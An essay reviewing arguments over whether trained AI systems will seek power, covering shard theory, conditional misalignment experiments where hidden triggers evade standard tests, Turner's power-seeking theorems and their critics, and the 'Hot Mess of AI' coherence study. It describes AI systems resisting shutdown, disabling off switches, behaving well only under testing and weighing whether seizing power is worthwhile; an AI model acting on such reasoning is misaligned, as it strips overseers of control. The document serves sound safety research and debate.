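Yudkowsky and Soares expect that in a powerful system, the gap between what developers reward and what they get will become disastrous. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another of the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare training with natural selection. Natural selection gave squirrels an instinct to hoard nuts, which was much easier to produce than a brain sophisticated enough to hide nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and reproduce. Squirrels also had to survive winters before they could have evolved such a brain.

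Humans like sugar for similar reasons. Sweetness was a good proxy for nutrition when our ancestors had to find their own food, and a taste for it was easier to evolve than an understanding of metabolism. Now that we can manufacture whatever tastes best, the same preference makes people ill. Yudkowsky and Soares call such proxies brittle because they diverge from their original purpose as a creature gains intelligence and technology. Even the beaver relies on a proxy, plugging holes where it hears running water. Studies have found that it ignores visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

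Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots' habit of flattering users came from training. Raters rewarded answers they liked, which were often helpful, but the models seem to have learned an impulse more to please users than to help them. This impulse is particularly harmful to users at risk of psychosis. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to acquire many odd impulses like this one and to cause human extinction as a side effect of satisfying them.

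*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the same collection, disputes the hope that any intelligent mind would come to share at least some of our drives, such as curiosity. It argues that a machine could investigate things because it had calculated that the information might be useful, without enjoying finding out. It also describes a hypothetical mind that cares about 200 strange things, including an inhuman kind of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly, and adds them up into one score. That mind would refuse an offer to be made happy, for the same reason that Häggström's paperclip machine would keep its goal.

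The example shows, as Yudkowsky and Soares intend, that a capable mind need not resemble ours. They do not predict that the first superintelligence will work like this. But a mind that adds everything into one score is still an expected utility maximiser, though one with untidy preferences, and it isn't clear that training would combine a system's drives so neatly.

### Drives that bargain

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a different picture of untidy drives, called "shard theory". A shard is an influence on decisions that grew out of past rewards and becomes active in situations like those that formed it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who finds it rewarding to see a friend smile. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, and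 the person gradually develops something like a friendship shard.

Pope and Turner developed shard theory for humans. *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells their example of a baby who likes juice and learns to grab the pouch, move around to look for it, and think about where it might be. The same account might apply to AI because AI systems also learn by reinforcement. A system could have one shard that steers it towards finishing a program, another towards pleasing the user and a third towards following the rules. When a situation activates several shards, the system's action is in effect a compromise between them.

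On this view, we should ask which drives are active in a given situation and how strong they are, rather than what such a system ultimately wants. This offers some hope, because developers might not have to get all of a system's values right. A moderate concern for people could block a plan that harmed them, provided the concern was active when the system considered the plan. But a concern that developed in polite conversations might not be active when an agent is working unsupervised on a broken server and has the administrator's password.

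Shard theory has no agreed mathematical description and no established method for finding a shard among a network's weights. Some critics think it underrates inheritance in humans, since twin studies suggest that genes account for part of the variation in people's biases. A commenter on *Shard theory is it true for humans* accepted the theory for very basic learning systems but wondered whether larger ones, deployed for longer, might develop higher-level goals. If they did, the bargaining between shards could give way to something closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's single score.

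### Would learned values be close enough?

Neither picture shows how far a system's values would be from ours. Grace argues that they don't have to match exactly. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions after long reflection, so there is a range of acceptable values. A future decided by an AI within that range would be no worse, on average, than one decided by some other human.

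Grace also thinks training might give a system values within this range. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out a single human value, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but an image generator trained on photographs almost never does. She makes a large exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values. If training accidentally produced such a system, its real values could be almost anything.

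The comparison with faces gives reason for optimism about how much a network can learn from examples, but an image generator usually makes faces like those in its training data. A powerful AI would have to apply what it had learned to choices unlike any in its training, and the CoinRun agent went wrong when its situation differed from its training.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, are more confident. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they conclude that "you do get what you train for." They write that critics accuse them of working towards the destruction of the world, so they have an obvious interest in the question. They object that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what it learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network directly. They think training is more like the way a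 human brain learns, and give the example of someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest and will predictably condemn it too.

They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of alien behaviour in current models, such as blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism, are all recognisably human. Most AI systems behave well in many kinds of situations that their training didn't include. We could suspect them of hiding other motives, but without specific evidence that would be like suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of trying to poison us.

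Their objection to the comparison with evolution is good, but it does not remove the problem. The CoinRun researchers could also adjust every weight in their agent, but this did not help because the training levels gave them no reason to prefer one set of weights to another. Similarly, merchants in medieval Europe had learned that lending at interest was forbidden, but the rule left them more room than its teachers intended, and they devised contracts that got around it.

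The research on personas supports Barnett and his co-authors on one point, which is that a language model whose narrow training goes wrong looks much more like a villain from human fiction than like a mind devoted to symmetry. This is only mildly reassuring. A commenter on their essay doubted that preferences have to be alien to be dangerous, and thought that a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also pose a high risk of disaster.

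### No goal statement to read

Loosemore expected systems without an explicit goal to be safer because each of their decisions depends on so much context. Context does help today's models in ordinary use, where they usually understand what people mean and act on it. But this sensitivity to context can also keep tests from revealing a fault.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes. Every fish dish contained something poisonous, and every other dish was safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. They saw the same pattern when insecure code made up 20% of the training data and ordinary helpful conversations made up the rest. Fewer than 0.4%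 of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked it to format its answers like code.

Wang and colleagues found, encouragingly, that about 200 harmless examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave well again. But after Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 harmless examples, the models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original training data.

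An engineer can read an explicit goal, though she may not foresee its consequences, since "maximise human happiness" looks harmless. If an agent had been programmed to "move right", the mistake would have been easy to catch before anyone ran it. Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to move right in training, so they had to move the coin to find out.

Researchers can partly make up for the missing statement by looking inside the network. Wang and colleagues could use the toxic persona feature to tell misaligned models from aligned ones, and it sometimes revealed misalignment before the models' answers did. However, they found the feature by comparing models they already knew were misaligned with ones that were not. It is much harder to search for a tendency that nobody has thought of and no test has yet revealed.

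The difficulty of checking a system's aims matters more for takeover than the protection Loosemore valued against a badly worded goal, because developers cannot safely give a system real power over people just to see which tendencies it shows.

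## Whether inconsistent goals still favour gaining power

If training gives a system a goal that nobody chose and nobody can read, the danger depends on what that goal leads the system to do. Premise 4 of the takeover argument is that most such goals favour gaining power. Omohundro and Bostrom defended this claim with examples, but examples can't show that it holds for most goals, and several researchers have tried to prove it. The best-known proof concerns agents that choose perfectly, and comparing it with a later proof that covers agents that choose badly helps show how much the claim depends on consistency.

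### A theorem about optimal agents

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model from reinforcement learning called a Markov decision process. An agent moves between a finite number of states and always knows which one it is in. Each state has a numerical reward, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward. It multiplies a reward one step away by a discount rate γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible discounted total.

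They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state, we work out how much an optimal agent could earn from there under each of many reward functions, and take the average:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward starting from s − reward of s itself)

The subtraction ignores the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit.

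Suppose an AI can either shut down for good or keep running and settle permanently into one of three occupations: proving theorems, sorting mail or counting birds. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The state that leads to the three occupations has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three such numbers.

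The same example shows why most goals favour staying on. If we draw the values of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. The best end state therefore has a 3/4 chance of being on the larger branch.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by rearrangement, so they do not need random draws. If the four end states have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign those values. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, which favour the smaller branch, and one of the occupations gets it in the other 18, which favour the larger branch. "Most reward functions favour the larger branch" means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

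The paper's main result on shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. Most reward functions, in the paper's sense of "most", lead such an agent to avoid ending up in any particular state, and shutdown is a state it can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on the game-over screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other final situations. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

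More power is not always better, even for these agents. Suppose one road leads to three towns and a shorter road leads to only two of them. The longer road gives more power, but a traveller who cares even slightly about time will take the shorter one unless the third town is the best. If the towns' values are random, the shorter road is the better choice two times out of three.

Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Real agents rarely know the exact state of the world, and learned policies are rarely optimal.

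### Agents that choose badly

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent choose optimally. It requires only that the agent be retargetable, meaning that a change in its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. A satnav is retargetable because the driver can type in a different address. An agent's settings might be its utility function or the reward developers use to train it.

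More exactly, suppose for every setting that makes the agent favour a small set of outcomes, we can find n rearranged settings that make it favour a larger set, without using any rearranged setting twice. Then at least n times as many rearrangements favour the larger set as the smaller one. With three end states against one, n is 3, which gives 3/4 again. "Most" now refers to the agent's possible settings, whether or not they are goals.

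Many ways of choosing pass this test. An agent that always picks the outcome it values least passes, because the worst of four end states is also on the larger branch three times out of four. So does a satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. Turner and Tadepalli gave one a choice between death by ghost, a cherry and an apple, with a threshold of 3. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. In two of them the satisficer was certain to choose a fruit, and in the other four it was equally likely to choose death or a fruit, so it never favoured death.

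These agents choose oddly, but each still has a single set of utilities. Suppose instead that the AI at the fork has circular preferences. It prefers theorems to mail, mail to birds and birds to theorems, and likes all three better than shutdown. It has no favourite, so suppose it ends up with each occupation a third of the time. Now consider every way of rearranging the four end states within this pattern of preferences. Shutdown comes bottom in a quarter of the arrangements, and the AI then never chooses it. In the other three-quarters, shutdown is one of the three options in the circle, and the AI chooses it a third of the time. Overall, the AI shuts down in 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 of cases and takes the larger branch in the remaining 3/4, the same proportions as for a consistent agent.

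Inconsistency matters when it weakens the link between the agent's goal and its choice of branch. If an agent acts on its goal only 40% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin between the branches, it takes the larger branch with probability 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.75 if it always acted on its goal.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of the larger branch |
|---|---|
| Heads for the end state it values most | 0.75 |
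| Heads for the end state it values least | 0.75 |
| Heads for an end state picked at random | 0.75 |
| Has circular preferences among three end states | 0.75 |
| Acts on its goal 40% of the time, otherwise tosses a coin between branches | 0.60 |
| Always tosses a coin between branches | 0.50 |

The third and last rows differ because aiming for a randomly chosen outcome is different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen place and randomly turning the steering wheel.

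The tendency can survive in a very weak form. An agent that acted on its goal 1% of the time would take the larger branch with probability 0.5025. Three-quarters of the possible assignments would still make it more likely to stay on than to shut down, so the theorem would apply in full, because it concerns how many goals favour power and sets no minimum on how much they favour it. An inconsistent agent also becomes less likely to still be running the more often it reaches the fork. If the 40% agent has a goal that favours staying on, it stays on with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 each time, so the chance that it is still running after ten forks is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, whereas a consistent agent with the same goal would certainly be running.

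Whether an agent tends to seek power depends more on what its settings control than on whether its preferences are coherent. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the player will die unless it goes down. If the agent's settings attach values to the five actions, four-fifths of the ways to rearrange those values favour some other action, so such agents tend to die. If the settings attach values to where the player ends up, most rearrangements favour going down and surviving. The tendency towards power therefore depends on choosing actions for their outcomes, which is consequentialist planning. Grace's household robot made of reflexes doesn't do this, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to protect itself.

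The agent must also be capable enough to reach the outcomes in question. One well-known learning algorithm from 2015 never left the game's first room, so no reward could make it go to the other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, because developers want systems they can direct towards many different tasks.

### Goals that nobody drew at random

Training doesn't assign goals at random, and Thorstad thinks this removes most of the theorems' force. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. He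 argues that an AI would be in a similar position if it had reasonably good training data and even an imperfect ability to learn values.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that some rearrangements are more likely than others because developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli also partly answer the objection by counting the settings of a training process, which people do vary, as well as the goals of a finished agent. But they still count every rearrangement equally, and developers have no reason to try most of them.

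The figure of 3/4 is therefore best understood as our estimate if we knew nothing about how the AI was made. If training reliably taught systems to value shutdown whenever people ask for it, the true figure could be close to zero. But training often does not fully determine the goal a system learns. The CoinRun agent's rewards fitted two goals equally well, reaching the coin and reaching the wall, and it learned the wrong one. We need to know how many of the goals that fit a system's training favour power in situations the training did not cover, and neither theorem addresses this.

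Thorstad is optimistic about the answer for language models. He put Russell's thought experiment about curing cancer to GPT-4o, which refused to infect everyone with tumours and gave sensible moral reasons. He also says that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to what a catastrophe would require, and that many of these cases involve very simple systems. His point about known cases is fair, but the GPT-4o exchange shows mainly that the model understands the objection. A system can understand what people want without giving it much weight when it acts, as the dispute over Loosemore's dopamine machine showed.

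He also objects to the counting itself. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the AI can move around in but never leave. If the AI in our example had to choose between ten Dreamland states and its three occupations, its favourite would be in Dreamland with probability 10/13, or about 77%. By the theorem's reasoning, most AI systems would choose Dreamland, and the problem would be easy to solve.

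One could reply that a clever AI would more likely see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises but points out that this reply gives up the method of counting states. If ten nearly identical states should count as one, we need to know which differences the AI cares about before we can count anything.

The argument can be repaired. In one version of the Montezuma example, Turner and Tadepalli make the reward depend on which items the player is carrying, such as a key or a sword, and rearrange the values of the items. Adding a hundred empty rooms would not affect the count of outcomes that differ in this way. A running AI can bring about many more different outcomes than one that has been shut down, so an AI that cares about the outside world would probably still favour the larger branch. But the argument then relies on an assumption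 about what AI systems will care about, which the theorems were meant to work without.

### Keeping options open and attacking people

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the assumption of random goals and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could be. He picks her desires at random and asks what she would do if she were perfectly rational. If she has five options, he counts one as "convergent" when she has more than a one-in-five chance of choosing it, so an option she would choose 25% of the time counts even though she would usually choose something else.

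He finds that Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her present desires, and options that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources, which make up the rest of Bostrom's list. The branch example shows the third bias, because the AI there avoids shutdown on the grounds that staying on leads to three end states. If staying on led to only one, the chance that the AI favours staying on would fall to 1/2.

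Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he probably won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that gaining power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know what the drawbacks would be for Sia without knowing something about her desires.

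Thorstad similarly notes that he could use the money from robbing a bank, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks the takeover argument needs a much stronger claim than that many agents will seek some power. This stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

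The theorems do not prove this stronger claim. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents will tend to gather resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense means disempowering anyone. An agent that wants to save whales also seeks power in their sense if it puts itself in a better position to save them. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow's work, adds that getting rid of people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

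However, people can also switch an AI off. An AI that aims to keep its options open has some reason to stop them, even if it isn't hostile. If it only disables its off switch while it finishes a job, people have lost control of it, but it hasn't taken over.

### The stadium builder

Even if most goal-directed agents would seek power, a particular useful AI might not. A critic of MIRI's argument calls overlooking this "diagnostic dilution", which means replacing a specific piece of information with a vaguer one that follows from it, and then ignoring the original. For example, a surgeon uses sharp knives at work, and most people who do so are cooks, but we shouldn't conclude that a surgeon is probably a cook.

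The critic's main example is an AI that builds football stadiums. It must pursue aims over a long time and get round obstacles, so it is goal-directed. Goal-directed agents in general supposedly have reasons to eliminate anyone who might stop them, so the stadium builder probably has them too. But we worked out that the builder must be goal-directed by imagining it ordering steel and dealing with contractors, and imagining the same work also shows us that it has no need to eliminate anyone. The argument reaches its conclusion only because it ignores these details of the builder's work.

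Some of the critic's readers replied that builders do face threats, such as squatters on the site, contractors who cheat, and hostile officials who refuse permits. If developers accidentally trained the AI to build stadiums whether or not this was legal, it might threaten the mayor. The critic had partly anticipated this and accepted that an AI under attack would have to deal with its attackers. But an AI that defends itself against hackers need not resist instructions from the people in charge of it.

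Another reader turned the argument into a calculation. Suppose 99% of goal-directed agents would remove threats but only half of stadium builders would. Since all stadium builders are goal-directed, the half that would not must be among the 1% of goal-directed agents that would not, so stadium builders make up at most 2% of goal-directed agents. The reader thought it implausible that systems able to carry out long projects were so rare, since they are the standard example of goal-directed agents.

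The critic replied that the 2% limit is easy to meet, because any specific kind of useful system would be a tiny part of the enormous class of agents that Bostrom's argument covers. This seems right if the class includes agents with every possible goal. It is less clear if the class includes only the systems that developers are likely to build, many of which will have learned to carry out long projects. The premise that would settle the matter, which the critic identified, is that a system trained on such projects picks up the habits of goal-directed agents in general, including those its work doesn't require. Only experiments can test whether training generalises in this way.

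A further reply was that building a stadium is a job with an end. An AI that had to run a stadium and maximize its income would always have a use for more power. It might buy up other businesses, or make everyone use its tickets as money.

### How much of a goal is enough

We can combine these points in a rough condition. Suppose an AI would achieve its goal with probability p₀ if it stayed within its limits. It could instead try to seize power, with probability q of succeeding, and would then achieve its goal with probability p₁. If the attempt failed, people would shut it down and it would achieve nothing. Let V be how much it values its goal and c how much it minds what it would have to do to people. Seizing power is worthwhile by its own standards if

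q × p₁ − p₀ > c / V

Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If she would succeed 98% of the time anyway, p₀ is 0.98, and seizing power could help only if the attempt was almost certain to work. It would also delay the milk. An AI that wants to cure ageing might instead have a 5% chance of doing so with the computers it is allowed to use. If it had a 30% chance of seizing many more, and a 90% chance of finding a cure once it had them, the left-hand side would be 0.27 − 0.05 = 0.22. The attempt would then be worthwhile unless the AI gave the harm to people more than about a fifth of the weight it gave the cure.

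The strength of the goal therefore matters only relative to everything else the AI cares about. Thorstad describes two ways an AI could get this balance badly wrong. It might give too little weight to the disempowerment of humans, which makes c too small, or value what it could feasibly achieve so highly that this outweighs the disempowerment, which makes V too large. He points out that much milder errors also count as misalignment. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that preference would give it no reason to conquer anyone.

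A goal also has to last long enough to repay the effort. In the branch example, suppose the AI has to pass through a corridor before it reaches the three occupations, and every reward, including the corridor's, is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The probability that an optimal AI prefers the corridor to shutdown is then

1/2 + γ/4

A very patient AI prefers the corridor to shutdown almost 75% of the time. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.5, the figure falls to 62.5%. An AI that cares only about the next step has no bias, because it ignores where the corridor leads. Seizing real power would take much longer than walking down a corridor, so a goal that expires within a day gives an AI little reason to try.

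An AI might try to make its goal last longer, and Gallow's second bias suggests that a rational agent would often protect its present desires. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if it does require this, protecting a desire to deliver a map by Friday doesn't make it a desire about Saturday.

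A goal's scope determines how much more the AI could achieve with power than without it. An AI that wants income from a stadium can always earn more, while one that wants milk delivered has nothing left to achieve once the milk arrives. A limited goal isn't automatically safe, because an AI could use extra power to make success a little more certain. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, explains that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. If any increase in the probability of success counts as promotion, almost any extra power would promote the delivery of milk. But by the condition above, Sia would seek that power only if she also thought the extra certainty outweighed the risk of failing, the delay and anything else she cared about.

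None of this requires V and c to stay the same from one occasion to the next. In a system with inconsistent goals, they might change with the wording of a request or the stage of a project, so the system could meet the condition at some times and not at others. Such a system would be safer than a consistent one that always met the condition, but less safe than a consistent one that never did. Most everyday tasks are far from meeting it, because an AI can finish them quickly with the resources it has. The tasks most likely to meet it are long, ambitious ones, such as curing ageing, that an AI would probably fail at if it stayed within its limits.

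## How consistent current models are

How often a system with inconsistent goals would find power worth seeking depends partly on how inconsistent it is, and researchers have begun to measure this in real models. Two groups measured different things, so their results could both be right even though they seem to conflict. One group reports that models' preferences become more coherent as the models get larger, while the other reports that models' mistakes become less coherent the longer the models work.

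### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Hot Mess of AI* how very capable AI systems will fail. A system might steadily pursue a goal nobody intended, as the paperclip maximiser does, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Both failures could kill people, but the takeover argument is about systems that pursue goals.

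To tell these failures apart, Hägele and colleagues run a model many times on the same task and split its average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is the gap between the target and the model's average result, and the variance measures how widely individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

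Error-incoherence is 0 if a model makes exactly the same error every time, and 1 if its results scatter but average out to the target. The table compares three systems that should all output 0.

| What the system outputs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in every run | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 in nine runs of ten, 10 in the tenth | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0 in nine runs of ten, 1 in the tenth | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

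In the middle row, the average output is 1, so bias² is 1. Nine runs fall 1 below the average and one run falls 9 above it, so the variance is (9 × 1 + 81)/10 = 9. The system in the bottom row has a hundredth of the error but the same error-incoherence, because the measure depends only on the relative proportions of bias² and variance.

Now let 0 stand for doing the job as asked and 10 for carrying out a harmful plan. The system in the middle row carries out the plan in one run of ten, perhaps with great skill, and still counts as 90% incoherent. More generally, suppose a system does one harmful thing of size h with probability p and otherwise behaves perfectly. Bias² is then p²h² and the variance is p(1 − p)h², so the error-incoherence is 1 − p, regardless of how bad the harm is or how competently the system causes it. An AI that put its project ahead of its instructions in one run in 100,000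 would score 0.99999. A system with a high score therefore doesn't usually do the harmful thing, but it may still act purposefully when it does.

### The tests

Bias is defined relative to a target, so Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks with clear right answers. Two were multiple-choice exams, GPQA in science and MMLU in general knowledge. In SWE-bench, an agent fixes a bug in a real software project, and automatic tests check the fix. They also asked models questions about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives.

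The researchers tested three models that were near the frontier in summer 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. To study the effect of size, they used Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion weights. Each model usually answered each question at least 30 times. On the exams, the researchers asked the frontier models for a probability for every answer, so that a model could express uncertainty by dividing the probability among several answers instead of guessing one. They used a version of the formula designed for probabilities, and got similar results with other versions.

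For SWE-bench, they recorded which automated tests each repair passed. Suppose there are ten tests. If the agent's repair fails the same one in every run, all of the error is bias. If it fails one at random each time, 90% of the error is variance.

### Longer runs and larger models

The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held across all the tasks, and Hägele and colleagues call it their most robust finding in a blog post about the paper. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so to check whether difficulty explained the pattern, the researchers compared the longer half of a model's attempts at the same question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent.

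Deliberately giving models more room to reason, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more chances to notice and correct their mistakes.

On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller ones'. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models still did better on the hard questions, but their variance fell more slowly than their bias. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 5 and a variance of 5, and a larger one has a bias² of 0.5 and a variance of 1.5. The larger model's total error is 80% lower, but its error-incoherence is 0.75 rather than 0.5.

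Hägele and colleagues saw the same thing in a much simpler setting. They trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

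One remedy is to average several attempts, which reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. The researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Averaging ten runs of the system in the middle row of the table would reduce its variance from 9 to 0.9 and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to about 0.47. This is much harder to do with an agent that acts in the world, because averaging can't undo an action such as deleting a customer's records.

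### Industrial accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The LessWrong user RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), mainly on the grounds that the technical measure has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by "incoherent". By that measure, a rock is perfectly coherent. RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of a thousandth and a bias of a millionth, which would count as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance, even though it hardly ever goes wrong.

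RobertM also thinks the paper's abstract overemphasizes the few cases where larger models were less consistent. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The small networks in the bowl experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path, which is different from being able to follow it but heading somewhere else.

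The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each step depends on its current state, and only a tiny fraction of possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal. RobertM answers, in a reply generated by Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, but training still produces them because it doesn't pick systems at random.

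One of the paper's authors accepted part of the criticism in the comments, agreeing that the word "coherence" had confused people and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post presents the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures. But the paper still concludes that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they probably won't be pursuing any stable goal. The measure can't establish this, because an AI that competently pursues a harmful plan in one run of ten would produce the same numbers.

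A commenter defended the paper with a better argument. We would expect a very capable model that had learned the wrong goal to fail the same way each time, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept running to the right, so scattered errors are some evidence against a wrong goal. RobertM replied that a model that behaved well only during tests could produce either consistent or scattered errors.

The commenter is right about goals that a test can reveal, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. But a goal of getting more computing power would give a model no reason to choose one wrong answer about chemistry over another, so its exam errors could vary just as much as those of a model with no goals.

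Hägele and colleagues describe a situation in which errors would become more consistent. A model can be biased because it fails to do what training rewarded, or because training rewarded the wrong thing. As models improve, their variance and their failures to do what training rewarded should both shrink. But better learning would not remove the bias caused by a wrong reward, which could eventually make up nearly all of the error. The researchers don't think wrong rewards were a serious problem in their own tasks, so their results are weak evidence about how models behave after training with a bad reward. They still regard such training as a danger.

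Others have questioned what the link with reasoning length shows. One critic suggests that for many exam questions, few answers have a short, plausible justification but many have a long one. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. This unpredictability would still matter to anyone who depends on a long run, but we couldn't infer much from it about the model's goals.

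Scattered errors may also have several causes. Another reader describes three agents that each take a harmful action. The first sees a safety warning early in a long task but has lost track of it by the time it acts. The second never looks for the warning, although one question would have revealed it. The third takes the warning fully into account and goes ahead because its values are wrong. To tell these cases apart, the reader proposes repeating the warning just before the decision or giving the agent a way to ask for more information. If the agent still does the harmful thing, its values are probably at fault.

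The reader guesses that lost information will explain most of the scatter on long tasks, which fits OpenAI's finding that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. If the guess is right, the scatter would be less reassuring, because an agent that pursued its task persistently in every run would still make inconsistent errors if it forgot a restriction in only some of them.

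### Ranking thermostats and companies

*The Hot Mess of AI* also includes a small survey that one of its authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, first published in 2023. Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked these entities by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell any of them his hypothesis that more intelligent entities are less coherent. In each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

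The survey had only eleven raters, who were told to judge how well an entity's behaviour fitted a single fixed utility function and how far it avoided undermining itself. This is different from judging error-incoherence. A commenter on RobertM's essay pointed out that an entity can meet one of these two criteria without meeting the other. Google has many aims and a thermostat has one simple aim, so Google will look less coherent even if its departments work together well. Someone who keeps making the same resolution and abandoning it is undermining himself, however simple his aim. The survey may therefore show mainly that people think intelligent entities have more complicated aims.

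### Staying with a task

Another commenter on the essay asked how AI agents could be getting less coherent when the whole industry is trying to make them work coherently for longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress on this with a measure called the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

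In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By these figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later figures were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026.

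An agent needs to be very reliable to complete a long task if any mistake ruins it. If the task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability s, it succeeds with probability sⁿ. To succeed half the time, it must get 99.3% of steps right if there are 100 of them, and 99.93% if there are 1,000. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so they can manage with less accuracy if they keep returning to the task after something goes wrong.

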